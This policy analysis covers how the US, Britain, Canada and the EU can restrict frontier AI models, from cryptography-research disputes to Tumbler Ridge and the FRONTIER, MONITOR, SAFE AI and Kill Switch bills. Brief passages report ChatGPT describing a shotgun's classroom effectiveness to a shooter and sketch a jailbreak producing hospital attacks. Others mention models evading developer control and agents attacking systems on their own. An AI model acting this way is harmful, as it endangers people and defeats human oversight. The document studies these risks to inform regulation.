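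In the 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms export licence to publish the code for Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech, because programmers use it to express ideas to each other as well as to run computers. She later held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, and ruled the same way after the government moved encryption licensing to the Commerce Department.

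In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her, two to one, because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, no firm deadline and no duty to defend a refusal in court. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it voted to rehear the case, so the panel's ruling is not binding precedent. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Another federal appeals court held in Junger v. Daley (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules violated the amendment.

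A mathematical paper is at least as expressive as source code, so a rule requiring the NSA's permission to publish one would be vulnerable to the same challenge. A month of computing in search of a weakness is much harder to describe as speech. If the government wanted to forbid that search, the lack of any statute authorizing a ban might be a greater obstacle than the First Amendment.

The companies may have cared little about these distinctions. An official who could not stop the research under a secrecy law could still put a company's contract at risk, or threaten its next model with an export order like the one Commerce issued in June.

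### The dispute of 1977 to 1981

The NSA first faced this problem in the 1970s, when university researchers began publishing serious work on codes. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that publishing or presenting such work could violate the arms export rules. Two students of Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, were about to present papers at a conference. Hellman presented the work himself, on the advice of a Stanford lawyer who was less sure the university could protect the students. Nobody was prosecuted. The next year, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that applying the rules to scientists' own cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional.

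Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, then sought an agreement with the universities. He had raised the possibility of a law restricting publication, but in 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, a universities' association, recommended voluntary review. Researchers would send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could explain its concerns and ask for changes. Researchers could ignore its advice or choose not to submit their papers. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraints were unnecessary and would damage research.

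The arrangement did more to ease the conflict between researchers and the NSA than to keep research secret. Some researchers submitted papers, and the NSA objected to few of them. Others never took part, and the field kept growing, including abroad. Pressure on a company could be more effective, though only for a time. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, but someone gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy activist, who posted it online.

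Secrecy may be easier to maintain in 2026, because only a few companies have models this capable and the government can talk to all of the American ones. But the reported pause is a much bigger request than the 1981 scheme, under which researchers could continue their work and were asked only to show the NSA their results before publication. A "first look" would resemble the 1981 scheme if a company could still publish over the NSA's objection. Otherwise, the agency would have a power that Congress never gave it in the earlier dispute.

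### The cases for research and for secrecy

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully. But Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, objects to slowing the discoveries themselves. People trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. Goldwasser also doubts that anyone can confine mathematics to one country or a handful of labs. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting the field. Still, the companies' findings support her first point, because the weaknesses had always existed and nobody could respond by replacing the affected methods until someone found them.

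Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, also warns that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave the government itself more exposed. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and expects foreign companies to do whatever research Americans cannot. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates are for AI in general and may not hold for code-breaking.

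The argument for secrecy is strongest for weaknesses that nobody can repair quickly. Replacing the internet's encryption takes years. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the problem is, don't expect to finish moving their own systems to new encryption until the first half of 2027. New encryption would not protect old messages that adversaries have already collected, and the NSA warned that they are already storing encrypted data to decrypt later. Publishing an attack could expose years of stored medical records or diplomatic cables.

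All of this supports withholding the findings, which Goldwasser could largely accept. The reason to pause the research itself is the risk of theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Spies can steal an attack even if the company never publishes it, so the only sure way to prevent the theft is not to develop the attack. This is a good argument for a short pause while a lab improves its security, or for moving the work to a small, isolated team, as the NSA reportedly proposed. The argument weakens the longer the pause lasts, because foreign researchers may find the same weaknesses on their own while American defenders have stopped looking.

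It also matters who sees the research first, because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them and might be tempted to keep a weakness secret and exploit it. There is no public evidence that it did so here, and its December warning pushed people to stop using vulnerable methods. Soghoian would rather have NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, speak for the government, and would let outside cryptographers be briefed and talk publicly about what they learn.

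## Britain and Canada without a frontier AI law

American officials could back their requests to AI developers with contracts, export controls and investigations. Britain and Canada have much less to bargain with. Neither has a law on frontier models or buys nearly as much AI as the US government. The leading developers are American companies or, like London-based Google DeepMind, are owned by one. Both governments have therefore relied mostly on what the companies agree to do.

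### What Britain's AI Security Institute can test

Britain set up its AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 to test advanced models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The institute is part of a government department, and no statute gives it power over companies. Its access to unreleased models began with an agreement between governments and technology firms that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced at the Bletchley Park summit that month, Newswav reported.

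The agreement took time to produce results. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta had not given the institute early access to their next models. By the end of that year, the institute had tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. It did so with its American counterpart, which also relies on agreements with developers.

Like any paying customer, the institute can test a public model, but it needs the developer's consent to see a model before release, switch off its safeguards or learn how the company monitors it. If testers found that an unreleased model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, they could warn the company and ministers, but they could not delay the release.

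Consent also affects what the institute can tell the government. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that on 29 November 2026 the institute's leaders warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Part of their evidence came from the companies. For instance, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) says the letter cited OpenAI's estimate that the use of its research agents in September was worth about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Only OpenAI could supply that figure, and the institute has no legal power to demand the records behind it.

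### The nearest British powers

The Online Safety Act 2023 comes closest to regulating chatbots. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a service. But Parliament wrote the Act for search engines and services where users see each other's posts. Ofcom said in 2024 that a chatbot could be covered if it searched several websites or let users share its output with others. That left out many private conversations with chatbots, and in February 2026 ministers promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

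Even with that extension, the Act would mainly concern illegal content and child protection. Ofcom could penalise a company whose chatbot produced child abuse images. It would have much more trouble using the Act against a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, since finding a flaw is often legal and useful.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or reverse deals that threaten national security. AI is one of 17 sectors in which buyers must notify the government of certain acquisitions. The Act also covers some transfers of technology, and in 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could also stop a hostile buyer from acquiring a British AI laboratory. But the Act did not exist when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and it applies when someone gains control of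 a company or an asset, so an existing owner can train and release a new model without triggering it.

### The postponed AI bill

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government promised to seek legislation on developers of the most powerful models. The bill was expected to be short, and perhaps to make the companies' testing promises binding. Ministers delayed it in early 2025, reportedly to stay close to the Trump administration, and later that year put it off again in favour of a broader bill that would also deal with copyright. In January 2026 a speaker in the House of Lords complained that the government had "stalled" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker objected partly because companies had to prepare for potentially heavy rules without knowing what they would be.

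Burnham became prime minister in July. In November he called for an international agreement on AI safety, and his announced plans included no bill on frontier models.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham had been planning since at least September to use this to negotiate a global agreement, presenting Britain as an "honest broker", as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and proposed a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four aims:

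- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He had questioned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that weekend about their research and what governments should do. All of this still depends on the companies' cooperation.

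There is a reasonable case for seeking an international agreement first. A model that escapes its developer's control in California could harm people in Leeds whatever British law requires, and a company facing strict rules in one medium-sized market might release its models there later. Common standards would also spare developers from repeating similar tests in every country.

But G20 declarations do not bind companies, so Britain would still need a statute to enforce any agreement. Parliament could now require developers that sell in Britain to report serious incidents and allow independent testing, which would put the second and third aims into law. It could amend those duties later to match an international text. Waiting makes more sense for technical standards that nobody has worked out yet than for a duty to report incidents.

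Burnham supports some technology regulation. He has promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours and extend cyber security rules to data centres. The bill would require a hospital to report a serious attack carried out with an AI model, but would not require the model's developer to test whether it could carry one out.

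### What happened before and after Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. According to Fortune (2026), the victims were Van Rootselaar's mother and stepbrother, five students and an educational assistant. About 25 other people were injured. Van Rootselaar then died by suicide at the school.

OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, the company's vice-president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and staff reviewed it. They banned it for breaking the usage policy but saw no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for telling the police. After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which its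 system for catching banned users had missed.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, only after the attack, an officer confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The company acknowledged that it had considered alerting Canadian authorities in 2025.

### What Canadian ministers could demand

Global News reported that Solomon had "summoned" OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa (*OpenAI reps summoned to Ottawa to discuss concerns following Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). A minister's summons is an invitation with no legal force. A parliamentary committee can issue a legally binding summons, but has little way to enforce it abroad. In 2019 a Canadian committee summoned Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook, and neither came.

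OpenAI had no duty to report, so ministers could not accuse it of breaking one. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) points out that Canadian and American privacy laws allow a company to disclose personal information in an emergency but do not require it. Two earlier bills, one on AI and one on online harms, had died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The Tyee (2026) observed that this left a voluntary code with no penalties.

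Other Canadian authorities did have powers. Police investigating a crime can ask a judge to order a company to hand over records. The federal privacy commissioner can compel evidence and had been investigating OpenAI with three provincial counterparts since 2023, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. But that investigation concerned whether the company had collected and used people's information without consent, and could not establish a duty to share more of that information with the police.

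The ministers could only threaten to legislate. After a meeting on 24 February, Solomon said he was disappointed that OpenAI had offered no substantial new safety measures. Justice Minister Sean Fraser said the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI did not make changes (Michael Geist's blog, 2026).

### What OpenAI conceded

O'Leary replied two days later that OpenAI would set up a direct contact with Canadian police, point distressed users to local help, and get better at detecting people who return after a ban. It had also made its criteria for telling the police more flexible, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a weapon and a time. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have told the police about the account it banned in June 2025.

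The admission is significant, but OpenAI had begun revising its criteria several months before the letter, and O'Leary did not mention any review of accounts banned under the old ones.

On 4 March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to give Solomon a report on the company's new systems for identifying high-risk users. Solomon said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's model, according to Global News (2026). The next day Altman agreed to apologise to the town and help draft recommendations on mandatory reporting, according to British Columbia's premier (CJDC-TV, *OpenAI CEO agreed to apologize to Tumbler Ridge community, says B.C. premier*). A local newspaper published his apology in April.

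Ministers got OpenAI to change its procedures within weeks, but they obtained much less information. In September the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described to the shooter how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. Solomon's office said he had not known of those specific conversations (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions*). This was seven months after he had called the company to Ottawa. There may have been good reasons to keep evidence in a criminal investigation from a minister, but Solomon had been negotiating over safeguards without knowing how badly they had reportedly failed.

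### Whether companies should have to report threats

CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues that an apology leaves the main problem unsolved, because companies still decide for themselves whether to report a threat and face no enforceable consequences if they get it wrong.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the same university, warned that a duty to report would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* adds that a company afraid of penalties would send police many ambiguous conversations. If reviewers flagged 5,000 accounts a year and five of those users were planning an attack, police would have to look into 1,000 people for each one planning an attack.

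CIGI, a Canadian think tank, also notes that police already knew about the shooter's mental health crises and the guns in the home, whereas OpenAI had seen only the chats. A company with so little information may misjudge a threat, but this is also a reason to tell the police, who could have combined the chats with what they knew. A narrow duty to report only the most serious cases would reduce false alarms, though someone would still have to read private conversations.

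### Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. It is best known for restricting social media accounts for children under 16, but it would also regulate large chatbot services. If a user expressed an intention to commit suicide or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Companies would also have to reduce the risk that their chatbots encourage violence. A new Digital Safety Commission could investigate and order changes.

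The bill is less strict about reporting to police. *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Osler, explains that each company would have to publish its criteria, "if any", for notifying police, with statistics on the notifications it made. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* adds that the Commission would issue guidelines on when companies should contact the RCMP.

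| | OpenAI in June 2025 | OpenAI's revised protocol | Bill C-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company tells police | It sees credible and imminent planning | It sees a possible risk of imminent violence, even without a stated target, means and time | The company sets its own criteria, with guidelines from the Commission |
| Outside checks | None by law | A promise of transparency | A published safety plan, inspections and investigations |
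| Penalty | None | None | Up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue for breaking the Act, but no general duty to report |

If the bill had been law in June 2025, OpenAI could probably have published its old threshold, applied it to this account and still not called the police. The duty to interrupt might have made more difference if the system had detected an intention to hurt someone in what the shooter wrote. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill despite its shortfalls, and in September asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

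The bill is not yet law. It was still in committee on 5 December, and members will turn to amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations. The bill also would not give Canada control over frontier models as such. It covers what public chatbots say to people, so it would impose no duty on a company that trained a model dangerously good at hacking and used it only internally.

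### The European Union's statute

Unlike Britain and Canada, the European Union has a law that covers frontier AI developers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has placed duties on developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission is not publicly known to have fined a developer or withdrawn a model under these powers, though it could have requested documents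 without announcing it.

### Market access, publicity and diplomacy

Britain and Canada are valuable markets, but a government generally needs a law to shut a company out of one. A general privacy law can sometimes be enough. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline there for about a month until it had made changes. Britain has a similar data protection law, but it would justify action over personal data, not over a model's ability to design a weapon.

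A government can also threaten to pass a new law, as Fraser did. The threat is more believable from a cabinet with a parliamentary majority than from an American president who needs Congress. But companies can respond by withdrawing services. When Canada required large platforms to pay news publishers in 2023, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there, while Google negotiated a payment of C$100 million a year. An AI developer could withhold a new model from Canadians, who might blame their government.

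Canada got most of what it obtained from OpenAI through publicity, and gave up almost nothing to get it. Publicity worked because eight people had died and the company's decision was easy to understand. Officials would struggle to create similar pressure over a weakness in an unreleased model, especially if they had learned of it in confidence and could lose their access by disclosing it.

Diplomacy has to go through Washington, which has more power over these companies and can use that power against its allies' interests. The June export order cut off users in Britain and Canada along with everyone else, and Trump refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption. He can also use trade as pressure. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A strict Canadian AI law could provoke the same response.

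Acting with other governments would make such pressure harder to apply. Solomon has discussed an international AI safety organisation with his counterparts, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Britain's record as a broker is weaker than Burnham suggests, since it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the 2025 AI summit in Paris. But few other countries can match its testing institute, and Burnham has offered them the institute's help. An ally that relied on the institute's results would have a reason to support its standards, as long as developers kept giving the institute models to test.

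## What the bills before Congress would add

The United States has no more law on frontier models than Britain or Canada, but members of Congress proposed several bills in 2026. The main ones would create an express power to stop a dangerous model. The executive has had to improvise that power from export rules, contracts and requests. The sponsors disagree about how great the danger must be, who should judge it, and whether a developer should need permission before releasing a model.

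### Five proposals

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June. The draft drew substantial criticism for overriding state laws, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged it harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption. Seven weeks after publishing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill with four cosponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan published a revised version in November, without Obernolte.

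Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The fifth proposal is a confidential draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that Politico published in October.

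The table gives the bills' main terms as sponsors and reporters have described them. The FRONTIER Act's terms come from the July text, except those on state laws.

| | Who decides | What triggers a block | Approval before release | Court review | Liability and penalties | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | No | Agency hearing, then federal courts in Washington | Up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an order | November version lets states go further |
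| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator, using independent evaluators | Refusal of approval; dangerous model | Yes | None reported | None reported | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce secretary, using government evaluators | "Serious and immediate danger" for emergency orders | Government testing; secretary can block release | "Due process" promised | Civil penalties; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Stronger laws survive |
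| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary, after consulting two other officials | System that can cause catastrophic harm | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, if Commerce asks | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No | Judge rules before any block | None reported | Overrides state frontier safety laws; Anthropic plans to revise this |

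In *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three newest bills. It is the only one under which the government would test models itself and set safety standards they must meet. Under it, CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that would create a full licensing system.

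The biggest change since the summer is to what states may do. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. It named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The November version sets a federal minimum instead. Maloy represents Utah, where a state AI bill failed after federal opposition. She supports the SAFE AI Act partly because it leaves room for state safeguards.

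California may act before Congress does. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a report commissioned by the state's governor recommends letting the state issue emergency shutdown orders, and the governor-elect has promised to start working on the report's recommendations in January.

### A flaw found three days after release

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue releases a model on a Monday. On Thursday CAISI finds that a simple jailbreak makes the model write working attacks on software used by 300 hospitals. Analysts expect $400 million in damage and cannot say how many patients would be hurt. The developer promises a better filter in ten days.

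The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires a foreseeable, material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Because $400 million falls short of that, the commerce secretary would have to rely on the danger to patients. If he made a preliminary finding that the danger was imminent, he could suspend the model for up to 45 days. He would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the flaw, unless there was no time. A final order would need a full written finding and would last 90 days, and he could renew it only on a new finding.

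The developer would probably reply that other public models can write the same attacks. Anthropic made much the same argument about Fable in June, when nothing in the export rules required Commerce to answer it. Under this bill the secretary would have to answer it, because for weapons, including cyber weapons, the bill counts only assistance "not otherwise publicly available". Lawyers could still dispute whether a competitor's jailbroken model counts as publicly available help.

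If the danger fell short of the threshold, the model would stay on sale while the government gathered information. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the text of the July bill, would require the largest developers to retain a licensed evaluator with access to their unredacted records. The government could order an extra assessment at any time. If the evaluator found the developer's safeguards no longer adequate, it would have seven days to report this and the developer would have another 21 days to respond to the government, so hospitals could be exposed for all 28 days.

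Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator would have approved the model before Monday. Reviewers might have found the jailbreak, but they could also have missed it, as developers' own testers do. The government could still have blocked the model on Thursday, but officials would have had to reverse an approval they had just given, which could have made them slower to act.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the company before release, so they would already know the model. Its emergency power also looks easier to use in this case. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the trigger as "a serious and immediate danger". Attacks on 300 hospitals could meet that standard regardless of the damage in dollars. The liability rule might help less, because it is better suited to an agent that breaks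 into a hospital on its own than to a criminal who tricks a chatbot into writing the attack.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Developers would have to maintain the technical means to carry out either order (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). This requirement would change little for a chatbot on the company's own servers, since Anthropic was already able to take Fable offline within hours. No developer could switch off copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

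Anthropic's draft would require the commerce secretary to seek a court order. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the threshold, which is close to the FRONTIER Act's and covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. According to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Commerce would need its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings, and the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, but a contested ruling could easily take longer than the ten days the developer needs for its filter.

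### The case for a power to block

The executive lacks a power that covers the right cases. It already acted fast in June, though speed is the most obvious argument for letting an official act first, because a jailbreak can spread online in an afternoon. Export controls require an export, so they are little use against a company whose American staff run a dangerous model on its own servers. OpenAI's agents were testing an unreleased model in the period that led to the Hugging Face hack. A FRONTIER Act order could suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its release, and the SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal use.

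Officials may also know things that a developer does not. If the National Security Agency learned that a foreign intelligence service was using a jailbreak, it might be unable to tell the company how it knew. This is a good reason to let an official act before a full hearing, but a weaker reason to let the official skip the hearing entirely, since federal judges can examine classified evidence in private.

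A statute could also end improvised action, and the FRONTIER Act goes furthest toward doing so. Its emergency section would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A president who used another route on those grounds would be defying Congress, and presidential power would be at its "lowest ebb", as Justice Jackson found Truman's to be in 1952. But the clause applies only to restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's June letter cited the risk of military-intelligence use and never mentioned cybersecurity. A later secretary could cite the same provision and argue that the order had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The clause also doesn't clearly cover a request that a company feels unable to refuse.

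### Objections and safeguards

The power to block a model could be used for political ends. The commerce secretary, whom the president can fire at will, could suspend a critic's model while leaving a supporter's alone. The July FRONTIER Act gives most of the routine work to a new under secretary, but *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the act creates this post in a single line and lets the secretary choose who fills it. An independent commission would offer less protection than it once did, now that the Supreme Court has let the president fire FTC commissioners at will.

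The bill relies on procedure instead. The secretary would have to state the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it, justify it at an expedited hearing if the developer asks for one, and send it to Congress. Lutnick gave Anthropic no criteria for reimposing the June controls and promised no hearing. These rules would therefore be an improvement, though they would mostly protect a developer after its model had gone offline.

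Anthropic's draft deals with this by requiring a judge to decide first. Hashim sees the draft as an attempt at self-protection by a company that a "capricious" executive had targeted. That may well be the motive, but every developer faces the danger of arbitrary orders, and a month later Hashim and colleagues themselves warned against relying on the executive in its current state. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, criticizes the draft for requiring the judge to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public without mentioning the harm of leaving it available. Congress could add that harm in one sentence and still require a judge's decision.

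Large firms might capture the system by shaping rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, or by controlling their own evaluators. To protect smaller competitors, the FRONTIER Act ties its duties to size, so only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain an evaluator. To keep evaluators independent, the bill would license them, regulate their conflicts of interest and have Congress's auditors report on their independence each year.

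Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock expects this to produce "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification, thinks a competitive market can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules, provided evaluators are held accountable for real-world outcomes. Bullock's objection is strongest where nobody can revoke a careless evaluator's licence. The SAFE AI Act avoids the problem by using government staff, though officials who work inside a company for years can also grow too close to it.

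Delay is mainly a problem for the MONITOR Act. If five developers each submitted six models a year and each review took 30 days, the regulator would need three teams working almost constantly. One team could review only 12 of the 30 models, leaving the rest to wait. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes the same point about CAISI's staffing in discussing a separate proposal for a release gate. It also suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. The FRONTIER Act avoids a queue by requiring no approval, but this means some dangers would be found only after release.

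The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most of the duties it places on developers would start 18 months after the bill became law. If it became law in March 2027, developers would not have to meet most of those duties until September 2028.

If courts decide that releasing a model is speech, the MONITOR Act would be the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because everyone would need official permission before publishing. Anthropic's draft comes closest to the rule for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland*, because officials would have to go to court themselves to stop a release. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the secretary, but the developer must request the hearing. The act's focus on physical harm and major property damage would still help the government defend it, since an official could not lawfully use the act against a model for its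 political opinions.

### Where the companies and the White House stand

The leading AI developers have been more willing to call for regulation than to accept specific rules. Schiff wrote in September that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation" (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Hashim and colleagues reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called in early December for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". These statements do not amount to support for the MONITOR Act, which would require approval for every advanced model. During the GPT-5.6 delay, OpenAI said it opposed making government previews a permanent requirement.

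Anthropic has been more specific and has drawn more criticism as a result. In June it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. Its spokesperson described the leaked draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", based on a framework the company had promoted since June. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, although Hashim thought it was better on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised changes. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

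Google and Meta both signed the White House accord, which is the best public guide to their positions. It does not commit either company to supporting a power to block.

Many advocacy groups want the government to set the standards. In September, ARI (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate for independent audits, mandatory rules written by officials rather than AI companies, and no federal limit on how strict state laws can be. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what they asked for.

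Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House in June as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that Trump remained opposed to regulation. In November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Yet Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's existing approach to new models. A president may also have practical reasons to keep that approach out of statute, since a law like the FRONTIER Act would add deadlines, hearings and judges.

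None of the bills is close to passing. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Some Republicans are interested. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the committee considering the FRONTIER Act, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). But bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump could veto whatever it passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.
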